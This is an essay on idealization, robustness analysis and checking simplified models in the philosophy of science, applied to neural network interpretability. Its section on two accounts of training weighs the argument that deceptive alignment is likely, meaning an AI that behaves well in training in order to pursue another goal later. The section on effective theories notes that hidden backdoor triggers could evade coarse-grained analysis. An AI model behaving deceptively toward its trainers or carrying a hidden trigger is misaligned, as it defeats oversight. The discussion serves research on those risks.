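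Potochnik argued in 2017 that scientists mostly don't work this way, but leave many idealizations in place permanently and make little effort to control their influence. According to Weingarten's *Productive Idealizations for Scientific Understanding* (2026), Potochnik's reason is that idealizations can reveal causal patterns. Other philosophers object to de-idealization because they take its goal to be a complete description of the target. Tarja Knuuttila and Mary Morgan add that scientists seldom start from such a description and simplify it, so they usually have no simplifying steps to reverse.

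Luo and Chua accept these objections to full de-idealization but not to partial checks. Nobody has a complete description of a hydrogen atom, and physicists in the 1920s knew nothing about the inside of a proton. If justification required a complete description, no model would be justified. A useful check only has to compare the model with something more realistic in the relevant respect, even if that is idealized in other ways. How close the two must be depends on the purpose. A stick figure is close enough to a person for studying how legs swing when walking, but not for studying facial expressions.

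This answers much of Potochnik's argument, because a scientist can check an assumption and then keep it, since the simpler model may still explain more or be easier to use. But Luo and Chua take their examples from physics, so they don't show that scientists in other fields usually check their assumptions.

Researchers have a complete description of a neural network, unlike an atom, because they have every parameter and can run the network. That description doesn't explain how the network works, but they can compare each partial correction to a simplified model directly with it.

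### Three kinds of check

Luo and Chua distinguish checks within a model, between models and by measurement. A check within a model turns the false assumption into an adjustable number. The ideal gas law, $PV = nRT$, is a special case of the van der Waals equation,

$$\left(P + \frac{a n^2}{V^2}\right)(V - nb) = nRT ,$$

where $a$ represents the attraction between molecules and $b$ their size. As $a$ and $b$ shrink to zero, the second equation turns into the first. At low pressure and high temperature the two terms hardly matter, so the simpler law is safe there. The interaction strength $c$ in the unit with output $3a + 2b + c\,ab$ plays the same part.

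This is the most rigorous kind of check, but it isn't always possible. Several false assumptions may depend on each other so closely that nobody can relax one alone. The result may also jump when the number reaches its idealized value, as the exponent did in the example from singular learning theory.

A check between models tests whether the same feature appears in a model of a different type. Early models of black holes assumed perfect symmetry and predicted singularities, where the theory breaks down. Physicists suspected the symmetry caused this prediction. Roger Penrose and Stephen Hawking then derived singularities from much more general conditions. Their definition of a singularity differed from the earlier one, so the check also depends on an argument that both definitions describe the same feature.

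To check a simplified model by measurement, scientists track the gap between its predictions and their observations as they refine it. The remaining gap, or residual, shows where the model is safe to use, and any pattern in it suggests what to correct. For example, the Moon's elliptical orbit slowly turns, and early calculations from Newton's law of gravity gave only half the observed rate. Some astronomers began to doubt the law. Then Alexis Clairaut carried the calculation one step further and recovered the missing half, which showed that the error came from the approximation.

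A single good fit is weaker evidence for a model than a gap between prediction and experiment that keeps shrinking as the model is refined. In the 1960s the Ising model, a very crude model of magnets that physicists also apply to gases, predicted a value of 5.2 for a number describing how a gas behaves near its critical point. Experiments gave about 4.2 and older theories 3, so at first the Ising model was only slightly closer. Later refinements narrowed its gap. The Bohr model's discrepancies persisted through many refinements, which was a major reason why physicists gave it up, even before Erwin Schrödinger's theory was available.

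### Addition by waves

Interpretability researchers have taken such checks furthest for modular addition, or clock arithmetic. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small one-layer network, with four attention heads and an MLP of 512 units, to add two numbers modulo 113. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network first memorized those pairs and only much later began to get the others right, a delayed improvement called grokking.

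Nanda and colleagues concluded that the network adds by combining waves. It first represents each number $a$ by the values $\cos(w_k a)$ and $\sin(w_k a)$, where $w_k = 2\pi k/113$, for a few whole numbers $k$ called frequencies. For each frequency, this places the numbers around a circle. The attention heads and the MLP then combine the two inputs using the identity

$$\cos(x+y) = \cos x\,\cos y - \sin x\,\sin y ,$$

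with $x = w_k a$ and $y = w_k b$, and a similar one for the sine. Finally, the network scores every possible answer $c$ by roughly

$$\sum_k \alpha_k \cos\big(w_k(a+b-c)\big) ,$$

where $\alpha_k$ is the strength of each wave. All the waves peak together at the right answer. Elsewhere they partly cancel.

The network used only five frequencies, so this formula needs five fitted strengths. It accounted for 95% of the variance in the logits. When Nanda and colleagues replaced the network's logits with the formula's, the loss on unseen pairs fell from $2.4 \times 10^{-7}$ to $4.7 \times 10^{-8}$. The simplified model is slightly better at addition than the network, so it does not reproduce the network's behavior exactly.

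The missing 5% never changes the answer on an unseen pair. The formula's loss is an average over 8,938 unseen pairs, and no pair's loss can be negative. Even if one pair accounted for all of it, that pair's loss would be only $8{,}938 \times 4.7 \times 10^{-8}$, or about 0.0004. The formula therefore gives the right answer a probability above 99.9% on every unseen pair. The same calculation for the network gives at least 99.7%, so the two always agree on the top choice for these pairs. An average error rarely settles the worst case, but this one does because it is tiny and covers every pair outside the training set.

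Nanda and colleagues also tested individual simplifications. Their account leaves out a path by which information bypasses the MLP. Cutting this path left the network's accuracy unchanged but roughly tripled or quadrupled the loss, depending on what they put in its place. They also replaced the activations of 433 MLP units with simple wave formulas, which raised the loss by only 3%. But when they removed the ten directions in the MLP's output that carry the five waves, the loss rose to 5.27, worse than random guessing.

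### An example modulo 7

A smaller case shows why the top choice is much more stable than the scores. Suppose a network adds modulo 7 and gives every wave a strength of 1. An answer's score then depends only on how far around the circle it is from the right answer.

| Distance from the right answer | Frequency 1 | Frequencies 1 and 2 | Frequencies 1, 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 3.00 |
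| 1 | 0.62 | 0.40 | −0.50 |
| 2 | −0.22 | −1.12 | −0.50 |
| 3 | −0.90 | −0.28 | −0.50 |
| Margin | 0.38 | 1.60 | 3.50 |

With frequency 1 alone, the right answer scores about 0.38 higher than its neighbours. By the margin rule, the top choice can't change if the error in each score is below half that margin, or about 0.19. Adding frequency 2 raises the margin to about 1.60 and the tolerance to about 0.80. The highest score doubles, but the margin more than quadruples because the second wave is low at the neighbouring answers, where the first wave scored closest to its peak.

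Omitted detail can change the exact scores without changing the answer. If it adds 0.3 to the score of a neighbouring answer, a network with frequencies 1 and 2 still gives the right sum, but a predicted score of 0.40 for that neighbour is wrong by 0.3. A researcher can therefore use the wave account to predict answers while knowing that its predictions of confidence are inaccurate.

### The Clock and the Pizza

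The wave account also assumes that the network multiplies a value from one input by a value from the other. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes networks that don't. Zhong and colleagues trained networks to add modulo 59, some with ordinary attention and some with attention that gave every position the same fixed weight. Both types learned the task and arranged the numbers in circles. Nanda and colleagues' algorithm adds angles, so Zhong and colleagues call it the Clock. It requires multiplication, which attention makes easy. Networks with the fixed weights learned a different method, which Zhong and colleagues call the Pizza.

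The Pizza algorithm averages the two points on the circle. The average lies inside the circle, and pairs with the same sum all fall on one line through the centre. Each possible answer therefore has its own two opposite slices, like slices of a pizza. To turn the direction of the line into an answer, the network has to double an angle $t$. It can do so approximately with absolute values, because $|\cos t| - |\sin t|$ is always within about 0.17 of $\cos 2t$. An MLP computes absolute values easily, since $|x| = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$. The trained networks use a more complicated version of this step, but for each frequency the score comes out close to

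$$\left|\cos\!\big(w_k(a-b)/2\big)\right|\,\cos\!\big(w_k(a+b-c)\big) .$$

The second factor is the Clock's score. The first is the distance of the average from the centre, which is zero when the two numbers lie opposite each other. On a 12-hour clock, 1 and 7 average to the centre, and so do 2 and 8. The network could not distinguish these pairs, even though their sums differ.

The Pizza's extra factor was visible in the network without working attention, where the logit of the right answer varied with the difference between the two inputs. The Clock formula doesn't allow this variation. Zhong and colleagues then reduced the network's representation of the numbers to a single circle and compared both formulas with the resulting logits. The Clock formula explained about 75% of the variance and the Pizza formula about 99%. This is a good example of Luo and Chua's check by measurement, because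 the pattern in what the Clock formula left unexplained pointed to the missing factor. But a researcher who had never thought of the Pizza might have accepted 75% as decent support for the wrong mechanism.

Suppose the network that adds modulo 7 turns out to use the Pizza with frequencies 1 and 2. The right answer's score and margin then depend on how far apart the inputs are, whereas under the Clock they are always 2.00 and 1.60.

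| Distance between the inputs | Score of the right answer | Margin | Tolerance per score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 1.60 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 1.52 | 1.10 | 0.55 |
| 2 | 0.85 | 0.51 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 1.12 | 0.76 | 0.38 |

The correct answer still scores highest for every pair, so this prediction holds after the correction, but the predicted tolerance does not. Somebody who relied on the Clock would believe that errors of up to 0.80 were harmless, when the limit for some pairs is 0.25. With frequency 1 alone, the tolerance for inputs three steps apart would be only 0.04. The second circle compensates where the first is weak. Zhong and colleagues saw the same effect in their Pizza network, which got 32.8% of sums right with one circle and 91.4% with three. The network with ordinary attention got 100% right with three.

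Zhong and colleagues trained many networks to find out when each mechanism appears. The attention in each network was a mixture of the learned pattern and a constant one. Networks with mostly learned attention tended towards the Clock, those with mostly constant attention tended towards the Pizza, and some seemed to combine the two. Wider networks needed more learned attention to adopt the Clock. Only 34% of the one-layer networks, and between 6% and 12% of those with two to four layers, arranged the numbers in circles by the strict test Zhong and colleagues used. The rest formed lines or more complicated curves, which they left for later study. These percentages depend on the mix of settings they tried, but the results show that networks can learn the task without forming circles.

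### Later revisions

*A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) points out that the wave description suits only modular addition, and studies a wider class of operations that includes shuffling objects. In its more general account, the network represents each element as a linear operation and carries out one after the other. For modular addition, these operations are rotations of a circle, which makes the wave description a special case.

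*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that this didn't yet unify the field, since even on modular addition, one-layer networks consisting only of an MLP used every available frequency, while those with attention used far fewer. But *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) describes a very different kind of network, an image generator that learned to add numbers presented as pictures, which also combines periodic features with trigonometric identities.

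Sometimes the false assumption is in the researchers' tools. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) argues that networks that multiply modulo a prime number seemed to need all frequencies, and so a messier algorithm than the one for addition, because researchers had looked for waves along the ordinary order of the numbers. Every nonzero number modulo a prime is a power of one fixed number, so multiplying two numbers means adding their exponents. Modulo 7, for example, the successive powers of 3 are 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1. To multiply 2 by 4, one adds their exponents, 2 and 4, to get 6, and the sixth power of 3 is 1, which is 8 modulo 7. When the numbers are ordered by exponent, a few frequencies are enough, and the network turns out to multiply by adding exponents.

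The predictions of the original wave account fared differently under these corrections:

| Prediction | Result |
|---|---|
| The right answer has the highest score | Holds for the Clock and the Pizza, and for the networks without circles |
| The network places numbers on circles | Holds for the Clock and the Pizza, fails in most of the networks Zhong and colleagues trained |
| The right answer's score doesn't depend on how far apart the inputs are | Fails for the Pizza |
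| With only one circle left, accuracy doesn't depend on how far apart the inputs are | Fails for the Pizza |

The first prediction is the most robust but the least informative, because the networks compared had all learned the task. Someone who wants to damage, repair or steer such a network needs the other predictions, which depend on the network's mechanism.

### Restoring what a replacement network misses

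In the addition networks, researchers could replace a false formula with a better one. In a large language model, they often can't say what the missing detail is, but they can measure its effect and add it back as a list of numbers. Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing* (2025) does this for a replacement network. On a chosen prompt, it adds the difference between the real and rebuilt activations as error terms and keeps the original network's attention patterns. The replacement then matches the original on that prompt by construction.

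The unit with output $3a + 2b + c\,ab$ shows the limits of such a match. Suppose $c$ is −1.5 and both features are present. The additive model gives 5 and the unit gives 3.5, so adding an error term of −1.5 makes the model exact on this input. Removing feature $b$ changes the unit's output to 3, which the additive model predicts correctly without an error term. Keeping the error term at −1.5 lowers the prediction to 1.5. The restored detail makes the prediction worse because it was correct only for the input on which it was measured.

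Fixed attention patterns have a similar weakness. If an intervention would make a head attend to a different word, a model with fixed attention can't predict the consequences. An exact match on one prompt is therefore no evidence that the model predicts the effects of interventions, and researchers have to test those predictions on the original network. They also need to know how much of the output comes from the error terms, because the model doesn't explain that part.

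### Effective theories

Physicists can sometimes argue that small-scale details hardly matter, whatever they are, which is a stronger justification than checking the details one by one. For example, engineers predict how water flows through a pipe using the water's density and viscosity, and the molecules affect the prediction only through those two numbers. A theory that works this way up to a known limit is called an effective theory.

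In particle physics the limit is a cutoff, an energy $\Lambda$ above which the theory isn't meant to apply. Higher energies correspond to shorter distances, so the cutoff leaves out the finest detail. As Weingarten explains, physicists account for the omitted physics by adjusting quantities in the theory, whose values they can take from experiments. They can then arrange the calculation in powers of $E/\Lambda$, where $E$ is the energy of the process they are studying. If $E$ is a tenth of $\Lambda$, the second-order terms are typically around 1% and the third-order terms around 0.1%. This lets physicists estimate the theory's error without knowing what they have left out.

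All this depends on a separation of scales, meaning that high-energy processes affect low-energy ones only in ways that a few adjusted quantities can capture. A 1975 proof by Thomas Appelquist and James Carazzone justifies this assumption in particle physics. Physicists find out which details matter through renormalization, in which they average out the finest details, rescale what is left and repeat. Influences that grow with repetition are called relevant, and those that shrink are called irrelevant. Systems that differ greatly in detail can behave the same way at large scales.

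Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*, propose looking for the same property in neural networks. Let $z$ be a network's coarse features, $y$ its fine details, and $X$ some behaviour that matters for safety. The aim is a guarantee of roughly the form

$$|X(z,y) - X(z,y')| \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for all } y, y' \text{ in a stated range.}$$

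If $X$ stands for each of the network's scores and $\varepsilon$ is less than half the margin of the coarse description, then by the margin rule no fine detail in that range can change the top choice. Such a bound would also cover details nobody had examined.

So far this is a research programme, and the evidence for it is indirect. Image generators that remove noise in stages settle overall shapes before textures. Larger sparse autoencoders split a feature for scientists into features for individuals such as Einstein and Turing. Physicists also have well-developed theories of idealized networks with infinitely wide layers. These examples suggest that networks organize information by scale, but none gives a value of $\varepsilon$ for a language model in use. Greenspan and colleagues don't claim that networks are renormalizable in the strict sense. They plan to start with a toy model and then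 build a general tool, and they expect proofs only in simple settings at first. Despite the paper's title, they treat a strict bound as the ideal and consider a probabilistic one reasonably achievable.

The analogy's biggest weakness is that networks have no natural scale like distance or energy in physics. Greenspan and colleagues discuss several candidates, including the length of the text and how much the activations vary along a direction, and expect that the right scale may combine some of them. It may also be hard to find a natural place for the cutoff. They cite gaps in some measurements of trained networks as encouraging signs, but Vaintrob, who co-wrote the proposal, had found no such gap in the singular values of trained weight matrices.

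A detail can also look negligible but strongly affect behaviour. A secret phrase that triggers harmful behaviour would almost never occur in ordinary text, so the direction that detects it would contribute almost nothing to the variation, and a method that ranks directions by variation would discard it. Greenspan and colleagues list a related failure, in which a feature shrinks under coarse-graining but still has a large effect on behaviour. The risk is greater for networks than for water, because someone who trains a network can hide a trigger on purpose. To test a proposed cutoff, researchers can disturb the directions classed as irrelevant and measure whether the behaviour changes by more than $\varepsilon$, although passing this test wouldn't prove the bound.

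## Comparing independently built models

Researchers can check a false assumption directly only if they have something more realistic to replace it. Often they have only other models that are false in different ways, but they can still compare those models' predictions. If models with different false assumptions make the same prediction, it probably doesn't depend on any one of those assumptions. Philosophers call this robustness analysis. It goes further than rerunning one method with other settings, because the models can come from different methods or theories.

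### Levins's independent lies

The biologist Richard Levins gave the classic argument for comparing independently built models in *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology* (1966). He argued that a fully faithful model of an ecosystem might need 100 simultaneous equations and hundreds of parameters, some of which would take a lifetime to measure, and that its solution would mean nothing to a human reader. Biologists therefore simplify, but then they can't easily tell whether a result comes from the biology or from the simplifications. Levins proposed treating the same problem with several models that share a biological assumption but simplify differently. He wrote that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies", and called a result that follows from all the models a robust theorem.

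His example was the claim that species evolve to tolerate a wider range of conditions when their environment is uncertain. One of his models has only two kinds of environment and assumes that fitness falls off in the same way for every variety of the species. Another has a continuous range of environments and lets fitness vary in any way, as long as the total stays fixed. Both ignore genetics, so he added a third in which a single gene with two variants determines fitness. All three support the claim.

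They do so because in all three, growth multiplies from one generation to the next. In an invented example, a specialist leaves 1.9 offspring in wet conditions and 0.1 in dry ones, while a generalist leaves 1 in both. If 60% of the land is always wet and the rest is always dry, the specialist averages $0.6 \times 1.9 + 0.4 \times 0.1 = 1.18$ offspring and outgrows the generalist. If the whole region is wet in six years out of ten and dry in the other four, the specialist population multiplies by about $1.9^{0.6} \times 0.1^{0.4} \approx 0.59$ a year and dies out.

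Levins also described a case where agreement was misleading. The simplest equation for a population of size $x$ with a natural growth rate $r$ and an upper limit $K$ set by the environment is

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = \frac{r\,x\,(K - x)}{K} .$$

This equation implies that species with a higher growth rate have smaller populations on average. Another biologist, Egbert Leigh, found the same result in a model with many predators and prey and no limit $K$. But Levins traced both results to one feature of the models. A high $r$ speeds up both growth when the population is small and the crash when it is too large. Nobody had meant $r$ to include the crash, and in real species a higher growth rate may not make the crash faster. The result also reverses if something else kills a fraction $p$ of the population per unit of time, because the population then settles at $K(1 - p/r)$, which is larger when $r$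 is larger.

The philosopher William Wimsatt applied the idea far beyond mathematical models. In *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination* (1981), he treated it as part of a long tradition of using several methods to "triangulate" on one object or result. He called something robust if it stays the same across different ways of detecting, measuring or deriving it, as when a person can both see and touch an object. He also asked researchers to explain cases where the methods disagree. He used the term pseudo-robustness for agreement between methods that only seem independent, which describes the agreement between the two models of growth rates.

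### An objection and two replies

*A Critical Assessment of Levins's The Strategy of Model Building* (Orzack and Sober, 1993) objects that agreement between models is not evidence about the world. If a researcher knows that at least one of the models is true, whatever they all imply is true. But if all of them are false, or if nobody knows whether any is true, their agreement proves nothing, because false models can all imply the same false conclusion. Interpretability researchers know that their simplified models are false, so the objection applies fully to those models.

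Levins (1993), in *A Response to Orzack and Sober*, replied that useful models are partly true and partly false, and that the point of comparing them is to find out what follows from the true part. Let $C$ be the part that all the models share and $V_i$ the part peculiar to model $i$. If $C$ together with each $V_i$ implies a result $R$, then

$$C \;\text{and}\; (V_1 \text{ or } V_2 \text{ or } V_3 \text{ or } \dots) \;\Rightarrow\; R .$$

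If the $V_i$ cover every possibility, $C$ alone implies $R$. If they don't, more varied $V_i$ still give more reason to think $R$ depends on $C$ and not on the simplifications. Either way, researchers need separate evidence for $C$. In his reply, Levins partly concedes the objection, because when the $V_i$ cover every possibility and $C$ is true, one of the models must also be true.

The philosopher Michael Weisberg worked out what such a comparison can establish. Weisberg (2005), in *Robustness Analysis*, used a well-known model of prey $V$ and predators $P$:

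$$\frac{dV}{dt} = rV - aVP, \qquad \frac{dP}{dt} = b\,aVP - mP .$$

Here $r$ is the growth rate of the prey, $m$ the death rate of the predators, $a$ the rate at which predators catch prey, and $b$ the rate at which they turn prey into offspring. Setting both equations to zero gives the average populations, $P = r/a$ and $V = m/(ab)$. A pesticide that kills both species lowers $r$ and raises $m$, so it leaves fewer predators and, surprisingly, more prey. This is the Volterra principle. If the prey also have an upper limit $K$, the average number of prey is unchanged and the number of predators becomes

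$$P = \frac{r}{a}\left(1 - \frac{m}{abK}\right),$$

which the pesticide still lowers. The principle also survives in a model where predators eat only until they are full. The simple model also predicts that the populations will rise and fall in regular cycles forever, but this prediction disappears as soon as the prey have any upper limit.

Weisberg states the robust theorem as a conditional. Other things being equal, if prey growth mostly controls the number of predators and predator deaths mostly control the number of prey, a general pesticide will increase the prey and reduce the predators. To apply this to a real lake, a biologist must show that the lake has this structure and that no other factor overrides the effect. Weisberg agrees with Orzack and Sober that comparing models doesn't by itself confirm anything. Scientists trust the conditional because equations of this kind have already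 represented such systems well.

He also suggests that if a sufficiently varied set of models shares a structure, the real system probably has it too. This inference is less convincing for neural networks. Several models may share a structure only because every available method imposes it, as sparse autoencoders do when they represent features as directions.

McLoone, Orzack and Sober objected in 2025 that whether a model implies a result is a matter of logic, so a perfect reasoner would already know it and could learn nothing by working it out. Lehtinen replies in *Inferential rules for confirmatory robustness* that real modellers often don't know which assumptions a result needs. When they derive it without one of the assumptions, they can reasonably become more confident that it depends on those that remain. Lehtinen accepts that this provides no direct empirical evidence for the result,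 but observations can support it indirectly if they have already confirmed the part that the models share.

### When models err together

The value of agreement depends heavily on whether the models would go wrong together. An example with invented probabilities treats each model as a fallible instrument. Suppose a prediction $q$ has a 20% chance of being true before anyone consults a model. Each model always predicts $q$ when $q$ is true, but also predicts it in 40% of the cases where $q$ is false. If $n$ models all predict $q$, then by Bayes' rule

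$$\text{odds of } q \text{ after} = \frac{\text{odds of } q \text{ before}}{P(\text{all } n \text{ predict } q \mid q \text{ is false})} .$$

The prior odds are 1 to 4, a probability of 20%. One model's prediction multiplies the odds by $1/0.4 = 2.5$, which raises the probability to 38%. If a second model errs independently, both are wrong in $0.4^2 = 16\%$ of the false cases, so their agreement multiplies the prior odds by 6.25 and raises the probability to 61%. If the second model is always wrong when the first is, the probability stays at 38%.

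Most real cases lie in between. Suppose a shared assumption misleads every model in 30% of the false cases, and in the rest each model errs independently one time in seven. Each model alone is still wrong in 40% of the false cases.

| How the models err | One model | Two agree | Ten agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 38% | 61% | 99.96% |
| Often together | 38% | 44% | 45% |
| Always together | 38% | 38% | 38% |

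Ten models that often err together support a prediction less than two independent ones do. If a shared assumption misleads all the models in a fraction $s$ of the cases where the prediction is false, their agreement can multiply the odds that the prediction is true by at most $1/s$, however many models there are. Researchers don't know $s$ for real models of neural networks, but they can lower it by choosing models that share fewer assumptions.

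### Two accounts of training

Hubinger has used agreement between two models of how training shapes an AI to support the prediction that deceptive alignment is likely. A deceptively aligned AI behaves well during training only so that it can pursue a different goal later. In the high path-dependence model, the outcome depends on the order in which the AI happens to learn things, so two training runs can end very differently. The low path-dependence model holds that training runs end similarly whatever the order, with the outcome largely determined by a preference for simple solutions. *In defense of probably wrong mechanistic models* calls the two models relatively independent and probably both wrong. Since they still seem to imply a similar prediction about deceptive alignment, Hubinger thinks their agreement lends it a lot of credence.

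In Levins's terms, path-dependence is the part that varies. The two accounts assume opposite extremes of it, so their agreement is a good reason to think we can use the prediction without settling how path-dependent real training is, unless training between the extremes behaves unlike both.

But the accounts share a great deal. Both start from an AI that pursues goals and comes to understand what its trainers reward. In both, the question is then which of the same three kinds of AI would result from training: one that has the trainers' goals built in, one that looks to the trainers to learn what to want, or one that only pretends to share their goals. The same person also developed both accounts, so an oversight in one could easily recur in the other.

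Suppose someone gives these shared assumptions a 50% chance of being right, and gives deceptive alignment a 60% chance if they are right and a 5% chance if they are wrong. The overall probability of deceptive alignment is then 32.5%. If the agreement raises the 60% to 80%, the overall probability rises to 42.5%. Further accounts with the same assumptions could never raise it above 52.5%. The agreement is therefore some evidence for deceptive alignment, but most of the remaining doubt is about the shared assumptions, which the agreement can't test.

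Published criticism has focused on those assumptions and on the low path-dependence account. One argument for expecting deceptive alignment is that many different goals would lead an AI to deceive its trainers, while few would make it honest. Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope objected in 2024 that similar counting would predict that networks fail on new data, because the functions that fit the training data but fail to generalize far outnumber those that generalize. Trained networks usually do generalize. Hubinger replied that one should count the programs or parameter settings that could produce a behaviour, rather than the functions, and that this way of counting favours simple solutions. Belrose and Pope also doubted that an AI's goal is a separate part whose content training could vary. The argument from agreement is harder to defend against this second objection, because the objection applies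 to both accounts.

### Many explanations of one small network

Researchers usually compare the few models they happen to have. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) instead used networks small enough to let them search through a huge number of possible explanations. Their main example is a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. They trained it to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of the inputs is true.

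They searched in two ways. In the first, they listed every circuit in the network and ran each one alone to see whether it still computed XOR perfectly. For each circuit that did, they looked for ways to assign every neuron a logic gate, such as AND or OR, that fitted its activations. They found 85 perfect circuits with about 536 interpretations each on average, or 45,543 explanations in total.

In the second search, they started with an algorithm and looked for groups of neurons that could hold its intermediate variables. An explanation passed if it predicted the output after every swap, that is, if its interchange intervention accuracy was 100%. They tried only two algorithms on this network and found perfect matches for both, in 159 different arrangements.

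Of the 56 XOR formulas up to a certain complexity, four perfectly matched another network of the same size. Two of these four differ only in what counts as true, so the same neuron stands for "A or B" in one formula and "neither A nor B" in the other. No prediction depends on the choice between these two, and no experiment could separate them, so the counts overstate how much the explanations conflict.

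Other differences between models are real. One formula fitted that network in two ways, with a different neuron representing "A or B" in each. Both versions correctly predict the effect of swapping the neuron they name. But if either were a complete description, swapping the other neuron would not change the output, and it does.

As Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the search that started with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 in the search that started with algorithms. These medians exclude networks where they found no explanation. No network had exactly one interpreted circuit. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to four gates.

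XOR has only four possible inputs, so a wrong explanation can pass far more easily than it could for a language model. To check a larger case, the researchers trained a network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, using two layers of 128 neurons followed by three layers of three neurons. They found 3,209 valid circuits in the small final layers alone. They couldn't search the larger layers, so this doesn't show how many explanations the whole network has.

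Choosing the simplest explanation didn't solve the problem, because no single one stood out as the sparsest. Méloux and colleagues also ask whether researchers need a unique explanation. Lagrange's and Hamilton's formulations of classical mechanics describe the world differently but always predict the same results, and physicists use whichever is convenient.

To justify a prediction, researchers only need to know whether the explanations that passed the tests agree on it. If they all agree, researchers can use any of them without deciding which is right, although all of them could still share a false assumption. If they disagree, none of them justifies the prediction, even if each has a perfect score, because the evidence doesn't favour any of them over the others. All the XOR circuits give the same answer on the inputs they were tested on, so any of them can be used to predict it. But an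 engineer can't use them to decide whether a neuron is safe to remove if some circuits include it and others don't.

### Finding where the models disagree

Researchers can often settle a disagreement with one more experiment, if they look for the right one. Another use of multiple models, which Levins mentions, is to work out their consequences until some of them differ. Two ways of computing XOR are a small example. One checks that at least one input is true and that not both are, and outputs "true" if both checks succeed. The other checks for "A without B" and for "B without A", and outputs "true" if either check succeeds.

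| A | B | A or B | Not both | A without B | B without A | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

These algorithms give the same output for all four inputs, so comparing outputs can't tell them apart, but an intervention can. Suppose one neuron holds either "A or B" or "A without B", and another holds the second variable of the same algorithm. A researcher runs the network with both inputs at 0, but gives the first neuron the value it has when both inputs are 1. If the neuron holds "A or B", that value is 1, "not both" is still 1, and the output becomes 1. If it holds "A without B", the value is 0 and the output stays 0.

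There are 16 ways to choose the two inputs for such a swap, and the algorithms predict different outputs for only six of them. A researcher who compares the predictions first can pick one of those six and needs only one test, instead of the several that random swaps might take.

The same approach works for larger models. Researchers can run two circuits on a large collection of texts and start with the texts on which their scores differ most. They can also knock out a component that one circuit includes and the other omits. For example, knocking out the name movers separates the indirect-object circuit with backup heads from the one without them. Researchers then make the same change in the network, discard any model that predicted the wrong result, and repeat with the rest. They only need to settle disagreements that affect the prediction of interest. If the network does something that none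 of the models predicted, the models probably share a false assumption.

An intervention can itself mislead. In a dispute described by Méloux and colleagues, Makelov and colleagues (2023) argued that changing activations along a direction can produce the predicted change in output by switching on a dormant pathway, which the network doesn't use on ordinary inputs. Wu and colleagues replied that an explanation found this way still predicts and controls the network. That may be enough for steering, but a test that works through a dormant pathway can't show which of two models describes the network's normal behaviour.

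### Disclosing the assumptions

Readers can judge whether two models are independent only if they know the assumptions behind each one. *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (Lin and Liu, 2026) says that every paper making a causal claim should state these assumptions. Lin and Liu borrow the idea of identification from economics, where researchers list the assumptions under which their data support one causal conclusion rather than another. In their view, a high faithfulness score shows that a circuit is consistent with the network, but not that it causes the behaviour.

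They ask authors to do five things:

1. Say in the abstract whether the claim is causal or only an association.
2. Name the strategy that supports a causal claim.
3. List the assumptions in a numbered section, with the reasons for believing them.
4. For each core assumption, test it, show how the conclusions change if it fails, or say what finding would count against it.
5. Discuss how the conclusions change if key assumptions fail.

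For the indirect-object circuit, the list would include the assumptions that the circuit contains every pathway for the task, that patching doesn't activate a parallel one, and that the logit difference captures the behaviour. Wang and colleagues tested the first assumption and reported where it failed, though they didn't call this identification. For sparse autoencoders, one assumption is that the method recovers the network's own features. Lin and Liu cite evidence against it from Leask and colleagues (2025), who found that about a third of the features in a larger autoencoder were missing from a smaller one for the same network.

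Lin and Liu examined ten well-known papers, and none had a section devoted to such assumptions, although six discussed some of them. They also report no such section in a sample of 30 papers, but the coders read only titles, abstracts and publication details, so they couldn't have seen one in the main text. The coders also often disagreed about whether a paper had partly disclosed its assumptions (kappa = 0.26). The ten papers were not a random sample either, so the audit is weak evidence about how common the omission is.

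Lin and Liu consider the objection that authors would fill the new section with standard phrases, and answer that reviewers should ask for real tests. Even a standard list would help a reader compare two papers. If both papers assume, for instance, that patching never activates a dormant pathway, and that assumption is false, they could be wrong in the same way, so their agreement shouldn't count as two independent results.
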